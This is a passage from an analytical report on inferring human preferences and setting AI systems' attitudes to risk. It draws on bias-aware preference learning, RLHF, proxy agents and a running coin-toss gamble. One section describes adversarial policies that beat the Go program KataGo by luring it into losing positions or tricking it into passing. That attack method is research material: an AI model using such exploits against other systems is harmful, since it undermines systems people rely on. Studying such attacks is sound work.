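One approach is to give the machine a model of a particular bias. Evans and colleagues modelled hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's value falls steeply at first as the delay grows, then more slowly. If a reward d days away is worth 1/(1 + d) of its face value, then $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, which is worth $55. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 today, more than $100 in 30 days, which is worth $3.23. Someone with this bias plans a month ahead to wait for the $110, but takes the $100 when the day comes.

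In one test, simulated people walked through a small grid of streets to find lunch. A naive walker set out for the vegetarian cafe, passed a donut shop and gave in. A sophisticated walker foresaw the temptation and took a longer route around the shop. A program inferred the walker's preferences, beliefs and biases together. After it saw one walker eat donuts twice and reach the cafe once by the long route, it gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the cafe. A program that didn't allow for bias inferred that the walker preferred donuts, and could account for the detour only as noise.

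Evans and colleagues checked the result against 50 human judges, of whom 54% also thought that the walker preferred the cafe. The margin of error was 7 points, so the judges may have been evenly split. Evans and colleagues want something better than human judgement to test such programs against. The program defines a preference as what the walker would value without the discounting. The detour is good evidence that the walker planned to avoid donuts, but the programmers chose to count that plan, rather than the craving, as the preference.

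Work on loss aversion involves the same decision. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulate a loss-averse person by keeping the rewards fixed and having the planner exaggerate the bad ones. They note that this is equivalent to a rational person whose rewards are already exaggerated. They call the simulated person irrational because they know the original rewards, but nobody knows a real person's rewards in this way.

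### Learning the biases from data

People have many biases, and a programmer may assume the wrong one. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, therefore tried to learn the planner from behaviour. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they had to add assumptions. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks, and either that the machine is given the person's aims in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

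The researchers simulated people with various biases moving around mazes, and gave each method 8,000 examples of behaviour. The method that was given the aims in some tasks learned a planner from 7,000 of the examples and inferred the aims behind the other 1,000. The researchers then measured what share of the maximum reward a machine would earn by pursuing the inferred aims.

| Method | Average share of the maximum reward |
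|---|---|
| Learned the planner, with aims known in some tasks | 89.5% |
| Learned the planner, starting from an optimal one | 86.4% |
| Assumed that people choose well with some noise | 79.7% |
| Assumed that people choose perfectly | 67.0% |
| Learned the planner, with no known aims and no optimal start | 2.6% |

Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones. But it required a neural network that plans only approximately, and Shah and colleagues think the approximation does more harm than learning the biases does good. When a simulated person chose perfectly, an exact planner earned 98.1% of the maximum reward and the learned planners earned about 87%. But the exact planner averaged only 71.9% across all the simulated people, because it did very badly with some who chose noisily. So the harm from approximation exceeds the benefit of learning the biases only when the exact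 planner's assumptions are nearly right.

The last row of the table shows that, without an optimal starting point, the method predicted the perfect chooser's moves in new mazes better than before (72.4% correct against 63.6%) but learned almost nothing about what that chooser wanted. Accurate predictions of a player's bets are therefore weak evidence that a machine understands the player's aims.

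*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also uses tasks with known aims, but learns to infer aims directly from behaviour, without a separate planner. In the running example of the gamble, the mirror could be such a task, and a machine could use a player's errors with mirrors to correct their choices between real gambles. But if the player mistakes mirrors for lotteries, as many people did with Bernheim and colleagues' riskless tasks, the machine will correct errors that the player never made in real gambles.

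### What a wrong model costs

Chan and colleagues found that a machine can learn more about what people want from biased choices than from rational ones, if it has the right model of the bias. They simulated drivers merging into traffic, each with one of four aims that differed in how much the driver valued speed. Drivers who planned far ahead behaved in much the same way whatever their aim. Among short-sighted drivers, those who valued speed enough went off the road to overtake, while the rest merged normally. The behaviour of the most short-sighted drivers supplied about half the information needed to identify their aim, compared with almost none for the most far-sighted.

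Random slips can also be informative. A player who never slips accepts the running gamble whether they care about money a little or a lot. A player who sometimes slips might accept it 62% of the time, while one who cares five times as much about each dollar would accept it 92% of the time. The machine can learn from these rates how much each player cares, but only if it knows how noisy their choices are.

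Chan and colleagues tested eight kinds of irrationality in small random problems. Their version of loss aversion was the only one that never made a person's preferences easier to infer than a rational person's. All their results also come from simulated people, so the study gives little reason for optimism about learning preferences from players who refuse the gamble in the running example.

When the machine wrongly treated a biased person as merely noisy, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. In many cases, it did much better when it assumed the right type of bias, even if it got the strength wrong. Hong and Bhatia (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a tiny, specially constructed bias can cause an error of any size in the inferred aims. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, the error grows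 at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person.

The kind of mistake matters too. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a wrong assumption about noise only rescales the inferred aims. If the player's α is 0.08 and the machine assumes 0.04, it infers that the player cares twice as much about everything as they really do, but it still ranks their options correctly. If the player's behaviour instead fits a slightly different aim from their real one, the machine's answer stays wrong however many more examples it gets.

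A machine can also misjudge what the player was able to do. If the player refused the gamble because they had no cash with them, the refusal is not evidence that they dislike losses. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows that misjudging a person's options can, in the extreme case, push the machine toward the opposite of what the person wants.

### Testing the person instead of watching

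A machine that can change what happens to someone may learn more than one that only watches. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer that sees which options a user picks but not what those options pay. Suppose a user chooses between two slot machines that pay out 60% and 40% of the time, and remembers a quarter of all losses as wins. To this user, the machines seem to pay out 70% and 55% of the time. An unbiased user whose machines really paid out at those rates would behave identically, so the observer could only guess which user it was watching.

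The observer can sometimes tell whether a user is biased by making one slot machine lose many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on the machine, but a user with confirmation bias, who discounts evidence against what they already believe, keeps playing it. The test relies on the bias growing with the user's confidence, and it can fail if the bias stays constant. It also costs users money if they are betting their own, because the observer deliberately makes them lose. The test doesn't directly cover loss aversion, which isn't a false belief about how often bets pay.

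### Assumptions that behaviour can't supply

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing assumptions normative because they concern which aims are likely and what counts as choosing well. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be.

Suppose a designer thinks there is a 70% chance that the player dislikes losses and a 30% chance that they miscalculate. Both explanations predict every refusal equally well, so the figures are the same after a thousand refusals. If a dollar won is worth the same under both explanations, accepting has an average value of

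0.3 × 25 − 0.7 × 22.75 = −8.4

and the machine should refuse. A designer who started with 40% and 60% instead would get +5.9 and have the machine accept. Their disagreement comes entirely from what they assumed before seeing any choices.

Suppose the player adds that they know they can lose only $100 but would hate to lose it. If 80% of players who really dislike losses would say this, and 40% of players who miscalculate would, the chance that this player really dislikes losses rises from 40% to 57%. Accepting then has an average value of −2.3, so the machine should refuse. But a researcher can't get the 80% and 40% figures by watching choices, because measuring them requires first knowing which players really dislike losses.

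The essay *Normative assumptions* considers several assumptions that designers might use, including that people are right about what they regret. If a player says "I knew it was the wrong decision when I made it", the machine treats the choice as a mistake. But people mislead others and themselves. A designer could train the machine on examples of unreliable statements, but other people would have to label the examples, and their biases would replace the player's. Trusting what people say after reflection has a similar problem, since someone has to decide which way of reflecting counts.

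Another assumption, which preference purification also needs, is that irrelevant details don't change a person's aims. The essay tests this on anchoring, in which people offer more for a product after hearing an unrelated high number. Nearly everyone calls this a bias. If the seller instead compliments some buyers and insults others, the flattered buyers may also offer more, but that seems less clearly irrational. If the exchange is broadcast to the world, paying the insulting seller less seems perfectly reasonable. In each case the setting affects the price, and we call the effect a bias only when we think the setting shouldn't matter.

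Even with a money pump, we call the choices a mistake because we judge that people don't care about making them for their own sake. A reader of the essay pointed out that someone who pays to go round in circles might enjoy making the choices, just as other people pay for a hobby.

These assumptions are normative, but some are more doubtful than others. A designer can defend ignoring a random number to almost any user, but ignoring a player's fear of losing $100 is much harder to defend because the user may well care about it.

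### What people click and what they want

Many systems already in use face this problem because they learn from clicks, purchases and viewing time. In *Human bias in algorithm design*, Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) argue that the designers of these systems confuse revealed preferences, which people show by what they do, with normative preferences, which are what people would rationally want. Netflix users, for example, tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream the lowbrow shows that the service recommends.

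The setting in which people choose can also mislead the algorithm. Suppose people save more for retirement when the money comes out of future raises than when it comes out of current pay. An algorithm trained on choices about future raises would learn that people want to save a lot, and one trained on choices about current pay would learn that they want to save little. Neither could detect the effect of the setting without a comparison group.

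Experiments provide some evidence that people's behaviour differs from their preferences. When researchers paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, the users reported greater well-being, and afterwards they used the site 22% less. Morewedge and colleagues take this as a sign that part of their earlier use was habit. An audit found that Facebook's newsfeed algorithm, which learned from quick decisions about what to read, favoured people's own social group more than an algorithm that learned from the slower decision of whom to befriend. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues more generally that clicks and views mostly record fast, emotional reactions.

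What people choose is sometimes close to what they say they want. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the interests that 698 users of a news service had listed with what they clicked. For 77% of them, the category they read most was one they had listed, although the lists missed much of the variety in their reading. A click outside the listed interests isn't necessarily a mistake. As Morewedge and colleagues note, someone may value learning about the economy but be able to handle only sports news after work.

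Morewedge and colleagues suggest that designers observe behaviour over longer periods, learn from people who make better decisions, and combine clicks with what users say they want. They advise against relying on statements alone because people often can't explain their own preferences. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found that ranking news by young adults' stated preferences was a promising addition to ranking by engagement. Its participants suspected that platforms rely on engagement because it is good for business, so better inference might not be enough to change what platforms do.

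A system can also create the behaviour it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a program that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they really like the products.

### Correcting biased feedback

Developers of language models face the same problem when they train on human feedback. People compare two answers, and the training program uses a formula like the one for accepting the gamble to infer how good each answer is. The formula's measure of reliability, β, is normally the same for every comparison. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes an alternative by Gong and Zhang, who infer people's false beliefs along with their aims.

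Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, instead give each comparison its own β. Another language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that bias influenced the person's choice. Then

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the threshold at which β falls to one half and k sets how sharply it falls. A choice that looks biased gets a β near 0 and has little influence on training.

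They tested this on questions about 29 kinds of bias, with simulated feedback that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. The original model gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time. After training, it did so about 1.8% of the time with a fixed β and 67.6% of the time with the adjusted β. The improvement depended on how well the judge recognised each bias. It exceeded 80 percentage points for each of the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, and was at most one point for the four that it recognised little better than chance.

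The researchers also had to tell the judge which answers were biased. Its scores were reversed for some kinds of bias, so they used 20 labelled examples of each kind to decide whether to change the sign. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, no amount of behaviour can determine that sign.

Suppose a developer applied the method to the running example of the gamble, and 70 of 100 people preferred an answer that advised refusing. Suppose also that θ is 0.5, k is 10, and the judge assigns a 90% probability of bias to each refusal and 20% to each acceptance. At the start of training, the 70 refusals would have less than a twentieth of the combined influence of the 30 acceptances, and the model would learn to recommend the bet.

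Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret people's choices only where long-running experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. That is a good answer for their example of rating a person as more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which violates the laws of probability. But those laws don't determine whether someone should refuse a bet that could lose $100, so in that case the model would learn the judge's opinion of loss aversion.

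## Does it matter for whom, and how often, the machine decides?

The example so far involves one machine deciding on one coin toss for one player. But a company that sets a machine's attitude to risk usually does so for all its users, and a bet that seems rash for one player can seem sensible when a hundred players each take it. Thoma argues that how much risk a machine should take depends on whether its designers consider each player's bet separately or all the bets together.

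### Standing in for the user or for the designer

Thoma calls a machine a proxy if it decides in place of people who, unlike the machine, can be morally responsible for the choice. Her moral proxy problem is that it is often unclear who these people are. A self-driving car could stand in for its owner, who would otherwise be driving, or for the manufacturer or the regulator, who control how thousands of cars behave.

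In the running example, a machine that stands in for a reluctant player should refuse the gamble. But to the company that sells the machine, refusing the bet for 100 such players looks far too cautious. If each player tosses their own coin once, the group is in the same position as one player who tosses 100 times, with an average total gain of $2,500 and about a 1.8% chance of an overall loss, even though each player has a 50% chance of losing.

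Thoma's examples concern lives because an extra life saved is worth as much as the one before, which may not be true of an extra dollar. In one example, an emergency service has a single rescue team, which can either save one person for certain at one accident or take an even chance of saving three at another. Thoma thinks a human coordinator could reasonably choose the certain rescue, even though the gamble saves 1.5 people on average. But over 100 such choices, always gambling saves 150 people on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than the 100 people saved by always choosing the certain rescue.

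In another example, a car has a 0.3% chance of killing a pedestrian if it stays in its lane and a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car if it changes lanes. Many drivers would stay in their lane to rule out killing two people. If cars face this choice 100,000 times, staying in lane kills 300 people on average and changing lanes kills 200.

Thoma concludes that a machine acting on behalf of a user may need to be risk-averse, while one acting on behalf of a designer or regulator should be risk-neutral. Most designers build machines to maximise the average value of some objective. In her view, by doing so they adopt the designer's perspective, usually without noticing.

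Expected utility theory makes it hard for one person to hold both attitudes. Suppose a player would refuse the running gamble however much money they had. They would then skip the last of 100 tosses whatever the first 99 brought, so they must prefer 99 tosses to 100. By the same reasoning they prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none, so they must refuse the whole series. Few real players are like this, since by Rabin's theorem they would also have to refuse extremely favorable large bets. Thoma's cases avoid the conflict because the user faces one choice and the designer faces thousands, so neither has to be inconsistent.

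Saying that the machine acts for both the user and the designer doesn't help. They could try to negotiate, but they would first have to agree whether they were negotiating about one toss or a hundred.

Thoma gives several reasons to side with the user. It seems unfair to blame car owners for choices that they didn't control and that make sense only across thousands of cars. Owners also have to live with the memory of a crash. And because reasonable people disagree about risk, companies and governments should arguably stay neutral and let each user choose a setting. But she rejects the argument that a fixed setting would be paternalistic. Overriding a user is paternalistic only if the choice belongs to the user, which is what the argument is meant to prove.

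On the other side, the designer's decision affects thousands of outcomes, and a designer who copies cautious drivers has to accept about 100 extra deaths. Luck also matters, because two owners may use identical cars in the same way and only one happens to meet a stumbling pedestrian. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin argue that it would be unfair to hold only the unlucky owner responsible. But siding with the designer gives companies and governments control over choices that individuals used to make, and some of the machine's choices will then conflict with what people think right even after reflection. Thoma leaves the problem open.

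### When large numbers don't help

Thoma assumes that the risks are independent, meaning that the result of one choice doesn't help predict the result of another. If all 100 players bet on the same coin toss, they either win $15,000 or lose $10,000 in total. The average is still a gain of $2,500, but the chance of an overall loss is back to 50%.

The table also covers cases in between, where groups of players share a coin. The last column treats the players' total as a single gamble and counts each lost dollar 1.955 times.

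| Separate coins | Players on each coin | Chance of an overall loss | Chance of losing the full $10,000 | Score of the total at λ = 1.955 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50% | 50% | −2,275 |
| 4 | 25 | 31% | 6% | +1,008 |
| 10 | 10 | 17% | 0.1% | +1,931 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.8% | almost none | +2,490 |

A company as loss-averse as the average study participant could accept the bet with 100 separate coins but should refuse it with one. A risk-neutral company would accept in both cases, but Thoma's reason for being risk-neutral was that the total is almost certain to be better, which isn't true with one coin. Her argument therefore depends on how many separate risks there are, and the number of users may be a poor guide to that.

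Copies of one program are especially likely to share risks. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that automated systems are often correlated, and point to sudden crashes in markets dominated by high-speed trading. Copies can also share a mistake. Suppose the software in Thoma's cars underestimates the danger of changing lanes, and the real chance of a fatal crash is 0.2%. Changing lanes then kills 400 people on average instead of 200, more than the 300 who die if the cars stay in lane. A larger fleet only makes this worse result more certain.

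A small average advantage also becomes reliable only over a very large number of decisions. Thoma considers a version of the rescue in which the gamble has a 34% chance of saving three people, so it saves 1.02 people on average. Over 100 rescues, always gambling still has about a 46% chance of saving fewer people than the certain option. It would take about 22,000 independent rescues to reduce that chance to 1.8%.

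### Who bears the loss

Even when the coins are independent, the $2,500 total doesn't help the players who lose, because it goes to other people. About 50 of the 100 players lose $100, and each of them can complain that the machine took a bet they would have refused. The same problem arises with a robot teacher, an example Thoma gave in a talk on her argument. The teacher has to trade off average exam results against the number of pupils who fail, and raising the average doesn't help a pupil who fails as a result.

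The complaint disappears if the players agree beforehand to share the total equally. Each then receives $25 on average, with only a 1.8% chance of a loss. At a λ of 1.955, a share scores +24.90, whereas a single toss scores −22.75, so players who would refuse a single toss would all accept the shared gamble. Without that agreement, the company is relying on a benefit that exists only for the group.

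People can't share lives in this way, but another argument for taking the gamble in the rescue case applies even to a single rescue. Suppose a resident is equally likely to be any of the four possible victims. If the service chooses the certain rescue, the resident has a 25% chance of being saved. If it gambles on the other accident, the chance is ¾ × ½ = 37.5%. So before any accident happens, every resident who wants to survive has a reason to prefer the gamble. Even with a 34% chance of success, gambling gives the resident a slightly better chance of being saved (25.5%).

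This argument supports risk neutrality about lives better than the appeal to large numbers does, because it gives each person affected a reason to accept the policy. It is weaker if some residents are much more likely than others to be in the accident that the service would pass over. It doesn't apply to the running gamble, where the policy of accepting gives each player the bet they don't want.

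A single player can also benefit from a large number of tosses. Suppose the machine accepts 100 tosses of the gamble for the same player over a year, so the whole gain goes to that player. If they care about the total for the year, the series scores +2,490 even with their loss aversion, so a machine acting for them should accept. If it refuses because it judges each toss alone, it makes the error called narrow framing.

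Clatterbuck and colleagues expect automation to make repeated choices more common. They imagine a bet that wins $1,000 or loses $750 on a coin toss, which many people would refuse once but accept 100 times. They put the average gain at $250 a bet, but with a fair coin it is $125. The chance of losing overall after 100 bets is about 7%. If machines let people make the same kind of choice far more often, caution about each choice makes less sense, and people who remain cautious may fall behind.

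A user's attitude to a single choice can also conflict with their attitude to many choices taken together. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe an investor who dislikes risk in each investment but also dislikes the risk of having too little money at retirement. Choosing safe investments every year makes that shortfall much more likely. A machine designed to defer to this investor has to decide which aversion takes priority. It makes sense to ask about retirement, since yearly results matter to most investors mainly because they add up.

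### Proxy agents and off-the-shelf tools

Clatterbuck and colleagues offer designers two models for a machine that acts on a user's behalf. A proxy agent represents the user and copies the user's attitude to risk. (Thoma uses "proxy" more broadly, to include machines that stand in for a designer.) People use an off-the-shelf tool to get a good result, and its developers set or tightly limit its attitude to risk.

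| | Proxy agent | Off-the-shelf tool |
|---|---|---|
| Whose attitude to risk it follows | The user's | One that the developers choose |
| How users control it | It adapts to them | They choose between tools |
| How users can predict it | They know what they would do themselves | They can look up its past results |
| Closest human example | A personal assistant | A menu of investment funds |

It matters whether the machine speaks for the user. An assistant that sends emails and arranges meetings in someone's name misrepresents them if it takes risks they would never take. People expect a travel agent to find a good flight, not to represent them in this way.

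Another consideration is whether people value their attitude to risk for its own sake. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a cautious person whose financial adviser secretly stakes their retirement savings on a wild bet and wins. If caution is only a way of getting money, the client has lost nothing, a view that favours tools. If the client also cares about not having their savings put at risk, the adviser has harmed them even though the bet paid off, which favours proxies. In the running gamble, a player who refuses because they need the money for rent would probably be content with any method that reliably protects the rent, while a player who simply hates gambling would object even if the bet won.

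A tool can still leave people some choice by offering a menu of options, as brokers do with investment funds. Charles Schwab published figures for three model portfolios from 1970 to 2014. An investment of $10,000 would have grown to about $390,000 in the conservative portfolio, with a worst loss of 14%, and to about $892,000 in the aggressive one, with a worst loss of 44%. Investors can see how much more they would have earned by taking more risk, and none of the three portfolios consists entirely of shares or entirely of bonds. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest similar records for AI travel assistants, such as how many flights each assistant's users missed and how long they waited in airports.

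Many designs fall between the models. A machine can start with a standard attitude and adapt to the user within limits, or be more cautious with large sums than with small ones. For the gamble, a reasonable design might follow the average payoff for bets of a few dollars and the player's own attitude for bets of $100 or more, since small bets put little at stake and their results accumulate.

### Limits on recklessness

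Clatterbuck and colleagues don't think a machine should copy every attitude to risk. A self-driving car shouldn't drive 30 miles an hour over the speed limit because its owner would. An investment assistant that copied an extreme risk-taker might put all their savings into lottery tickets.

These cases need different justifications. The speeding car endangers other people, who never agreed to the risk, so its owner's preference carries little weight. The lottery tickets harm mainly the person who wants them, so a limit on buying them is paternalistic. Clatterbuck and colleagues accept that such limits are controversial but argue that developers who know a setting is likely to ruin its users share responsibility for the result. They give no general rule for where recklessness begins, because that depends on the stakes and the context.

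Limiting the user's general attitude to risk may not be enough, because caution about one thing can cause recklessness about another. Someone terrified of being late is very cautious about lateness, and a car that follows this attitude may speed to get the best chance of arriving on time. Designers therefore have to limit what the car does, as well as how much risk its owner can ask for.

Large numbers of machines can also change how much risk other people have to take. In Chicago, traffic sometimes moves at 20 miles an hour over the limit, and cautious drivers have to keep up because driving much more slowly would be dangerous. Clatterbuck and colleagues worry that machines that take big risks could similarly push cautious people in markets to take more risk, for example by driving up prices until only people who take big risks can compete.

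### Finding out how much risk a person wants

A proxy agent has to know the user's attitude to risk. The obvious way to learn it is to offer the user a list of choices between gambles. In a well-known list by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, the safer option pays $2.00 or $1.60 and the riskier one pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher payment rises from 10% to 100% over ten rows. Someone who cares only about the average payoff chooses the safer option four times before switching, and someone more cautious switches later. In Holt and Laury's experiments, between 56% and 81% of participants were risk-averse, depending on the stakes.

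A travel assistant could use a similar list of journeys. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of two trips, one with a long layover and one with a short layover. The trip with the long layover has a 40% chance of taking 14 hours and a 60% chance of taking 16. The trip with the short layover has a 40% chance of taking 8 hours and a 60% chance of taking 20. Both take 15.2 hours on average, so a user who prefers the long layover is being cautious about time.

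But Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against relying on hypothetical choices of this kind. The answers change with the amounts, the probabilities and the method, and they predict real choices poorly. The same person may buy both insurance and lottery tickets. Clatterbuck and colleagues also advise against assuming that one formula, such as prospect theory, describes every user, because different people seem to follow different patterns and one person may follow several.

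Asking people directly how willing they are to take risks works better. Thomas Dohmen and his co-authors surveyed about 22,000 Germans and found that this question gave a fairly reliable measure, and that the answers predicted what people did in experiments with real money. A single general trait accounted for about 60% of the variation in people's attitudes to risk, so a good deal still depends on the situation.

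Records of what people did can help too, but people misremember how early they reached the airport, and someone's trading history doesn't show which other shares they considered. A machine can also start from averages for people of the same age or sex, but this risks stereotyping the user.

Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore suggest using the general question to put each user in a broad category, then adjusting as the machine makes choices. When something goes wrong, the machine could tell the user that the outcome had a 20% chance and ask whether they still want it to take such risks. This is more informative than asking whether they liked the result, because people may dislike an unlucky outcome and still approve of the decision.

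Often the machine only needs to know which broad category a person falls into. If the prize in the running gamble were $250, the machine should accept for anyone with a λ below 2.5, which includes many cautious people. With a prize of $150, the answer changes at a λ of 1.5, and no general question about willingness to take risks can distinguish 1.4 from 1.6. When a person's λ may be this close to the cutoff, the machine has to ask them about the bet itself.

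### Deciding for someone else

Sometimes a machine has to decide for people when their attitude to risk can't be found out. Lara Buchak, who defends risk-weighted utility, argues that anyone deciding in this situation should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Clatterbuck and colleagues report her example of a driver who takes other people to work and finds that the back seat belts are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to drive without seat belts, but not to fix them and arrive late, even if the passengers would all have preferred to leave at once.

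By this principle, the machine should refuse the running gamble for an unknown player if refusing is within reason. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that Buchak counts the harm of exposing people to a loss but not the harm of depriving them of a gain. Suppose the machine refuses for 100 unknown players, of whom only one would have refused. The other 99 each miss a bet worth $25 on average. Anyone who thinks the one unwanted bet matters more than the 99 missed ones is already very cautious, so the principle can't be used to show that caution is right. The seat belt example makes the principle seem more obvious than it is, because a short delay is trivial compared with a serious injury, while a $150 gain isn't trivial compared with a $100 loss.

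People who decide for others don't generally follow Buchak's principle when losses are possible. Evan Polman reported in *Self–Other Decision Making and Loss Aversion* (2012) that people are less loss-averse when they choose for someone else than for themselves. Ola Andersson and colleagues found the same in *Deciding for Others Reduces Loss Aversion* (2016), an experiment with real money and participants from the general Danish population. When no loss was possible, their participants took about as much risk for others as for themselves.

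These findings affect what counts as a departure, because a machine that decides for a player is in the position of a helper. Its choice should be compared with what most people would choose for someone else. At stakes of about $100, people's own λ seems to be close to 1.5, the level at which the running gamble becomes acceptable, so even a small reduction in λ could lead a typical helper to accept the gamble. The machine's choice might then differ from what most players choose for themselves but match what most people would choose for them.

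That agreement doesn't show that accepting is right. Helpers may see the bet more clearly because they aren't afraid of losing, or they may take the loss too lightly because it isn't theirs. Either would reduce loss aversion in the same way. The experiments would be more useful for judging machines if they also recorded whether the people affected were glad of the choices.

### Expecting the machine to choose as we would

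Users who pick a tool from a menu, or let a machine decide without giving it instructions, need to know how it will choose. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) tested whether people know this. In January 2025, they asked 300 people in the United States to make nine economic choices for themselves, then predict what an AI chatbot would choose on behalf of a busy user. Participants earned a bonus for coming within 10% of GPT-4o's average answer.

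In one task, participants could stake any part of 200 tokens on a 50% chance of getting back 2.5 times the stake. Someone who staked 100 tokens would win 150 or lose 100, as in the running gamble, but the amounts were much smaller because 1,000 tokens were worth only $1. In another task, they could stake up to 100 tokens on a 35% chance of getting back three times the stake. Both bets are favourable on average, so a risk-neutral agent would stake everything.

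| Average stake | Even chance of 2.5 times the stake (up to 200) | 35% chance of 3 times the stake (up to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, for themselves | 91.8 | 32.0 |
| Participants' prediction for the chatbot | 96.8 | 36.5 |
| GPT-4o | 123.1 | 11.8 |

GPT-4o was bolder than people in one task and more cautious in the other, but participants expected it to choose much as people did in both tasks. In all nine tasks, including those about patience, generosity and cooperation, participants' average prediction was much closer to people's choices than to the model's.

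Participants also expected the chatbot to resemble them personally. For each extra token they had staked on the even chance, they predicted that the chatbot would stake about 0.44 tokens more. Because they could have been repeating their own earlier answers, He and colleagues also had them predict the chatbot's choices in a task about giving money away that they had not done themselves. Participants who had been more generous in similar tasks still predicted a more generous chatbot. Participants who used AI more often were no better at predicting its choices.

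GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may match people more or less closely. People's tendency to expect a model to choose as they would is likely to persist as models change, because it doesn't depend on what the model does. People with different attitudes can't all be right to expect their own choice from a machine that gives everyone the same answer. In a second experiment, 300 other people projected their own choices onto other humans to a similar degree.

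He and colleagues show with a mathematical model how this could lead people to leave too many decisions to machines. In the model, the harm from a wrong choice grows with the square of its distance from what the user wants. Suppose a machine chooses what suits the average person, but a user with unusual tastes expects its choice to fall 44% of the way from the average person's preference to their own. The user then expects only 0.56², or about 31%, of the real harm, and may delegate a decision they would have been better off making themselves. Improving the machine can leave such users worse off if they respond by delegating more before it is good enough. The participants never had to decide whether to delegate, so we don't know how often this happens in practice.

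The error matters for consent. A loss-averse player may let a machine decide on the gamble because they assume it will refuse, as they would. If it accepts and the player loses, the company can't defend the loss by pointing out that the player chose to use the machine. The company would have a better defence if it had told the player beforehand that the machine accepts any 50-50 bet whose prize is larger than the possible loss.

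## Can outcomes or an impersonal standard settle the matter?

Reflection may leave a player undecided about the gamble, and the player's past choices may not reveal what they want. Judging the machine by its results seems to avoid both problems. If its choices are better than people's, it may not matter whether people would have made them. This works best where everyone agrees on the aim and someone can measure how well it is met.

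### Strange moves in Go

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones, and the one who controls more of the board wins. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone farther from the edge than players usually do in that kind of position. Google, DeepMind's owner, estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play there. A contributor to *what was so great about move 37*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, recalls that a commentator on the live broadcast put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it, assuming that someone had entered the move wrongly.

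AlphaGo won that game, and the match by four games to one. Google DeepMind's own account, *AlphaGo*, calls the move pivotal. But the main developer of KataGo, a newer and stronger program, writes in the LessWrong discussion that the move barely changed either player's chances and that other moves were about as good. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo would have made one exchange of stones before playing the same move. The commentator was wrong to take the move for a mistake, but AlphaGo's victory is weak evidence that it was brilliant.

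KataGo itself later lost to a much weaker player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat it. Using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, the attacking program won more than 97% of its games against a version stronger than any human. Even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, it lost 72% of the time. Amateurs can beat the attacking program, which wins by luring KataGo into a position where it can capture a large ring of KataGo's stones. Human experts have learned this tactic and used it to beat several top programs without a computer's help.

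An expert who watched KataGo ignore the danger to its stones would have been as surprised as the commentator was by move 37, but this time would have been right to see a mistake. How likely a surprising move is to be a blunder depends on how often the program blunders in similar positions. Suppose that 1% of a program's sound moves and 30% of its blunders surprise experts. If the program blunders once in 1,000 moves, a surprising move has only a 3% chance of being a blunder, but the chance rises to 77% if an opponent has found a weakness and the program blunders once in 10 moves.

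A program's overall record can be a poor guide to whether a particular move is a mistake. The developer of the Go program KataGo writes that the best programs are far better than people at judging quiet positions with many reasonable moves, but that professionals can occasionally out-calculate them in sharp fights. An expert's doubts about a strange move therefore deserve more weight in a sharp fight than in a quiet position.

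Even in Go, a critic has to know the rules before calling a move an error. In another of Wang and colleagues' attacks, the program left stones in KataGo's territory and got it to pass, which ended the game. Under the rules KataGo's developers had trained it to use, territory containing enemy stones didn't count, so KataGo lost. Human players normally remove hopeless stones like these before counting, and by that custom KataGo would probably have won.

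### Bad luck and bad decisions

Unlike Go, the gamble used throughout this report depends on a coin flip. A machine that accepts it loses the player $100 half the time. The machine makes the same choice with the same information however the coin lands, so the result can't make the choice good or bad. Psychologists use the term "outcome bias" for the tendency to judge a decision by its result. It can also lead people to excuse a bad decision, as when a machine accepts a bet despite having information that the coin is weighted against the player, and the player happens to win.

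Many results are better evidence than one, because good and bad luck tend to even out. However, even 100 results may not reveal the risk of a rare disaster. Suppose a machine keeps taking a bet that wins $1 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses $2,000 in the other. The bet loses about $1 on average, but the machine has about a 90% chance of making 100 bets without a loss. To judge the machine's decisions fairly, a critic would have to ask what chance of disaster it had assumed and whether the evidence supported that figure.

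A refused bet also often leaves no outcome to judge. If the machine accepts and loses, the player sees the $100 loss, but if it refuses, the host may never toss the coin, so nobody learns whether the player would have won $150. Someone who counts only visible losses will therefore tend to prefer a machine that refuses too often.

### When only some results are visible

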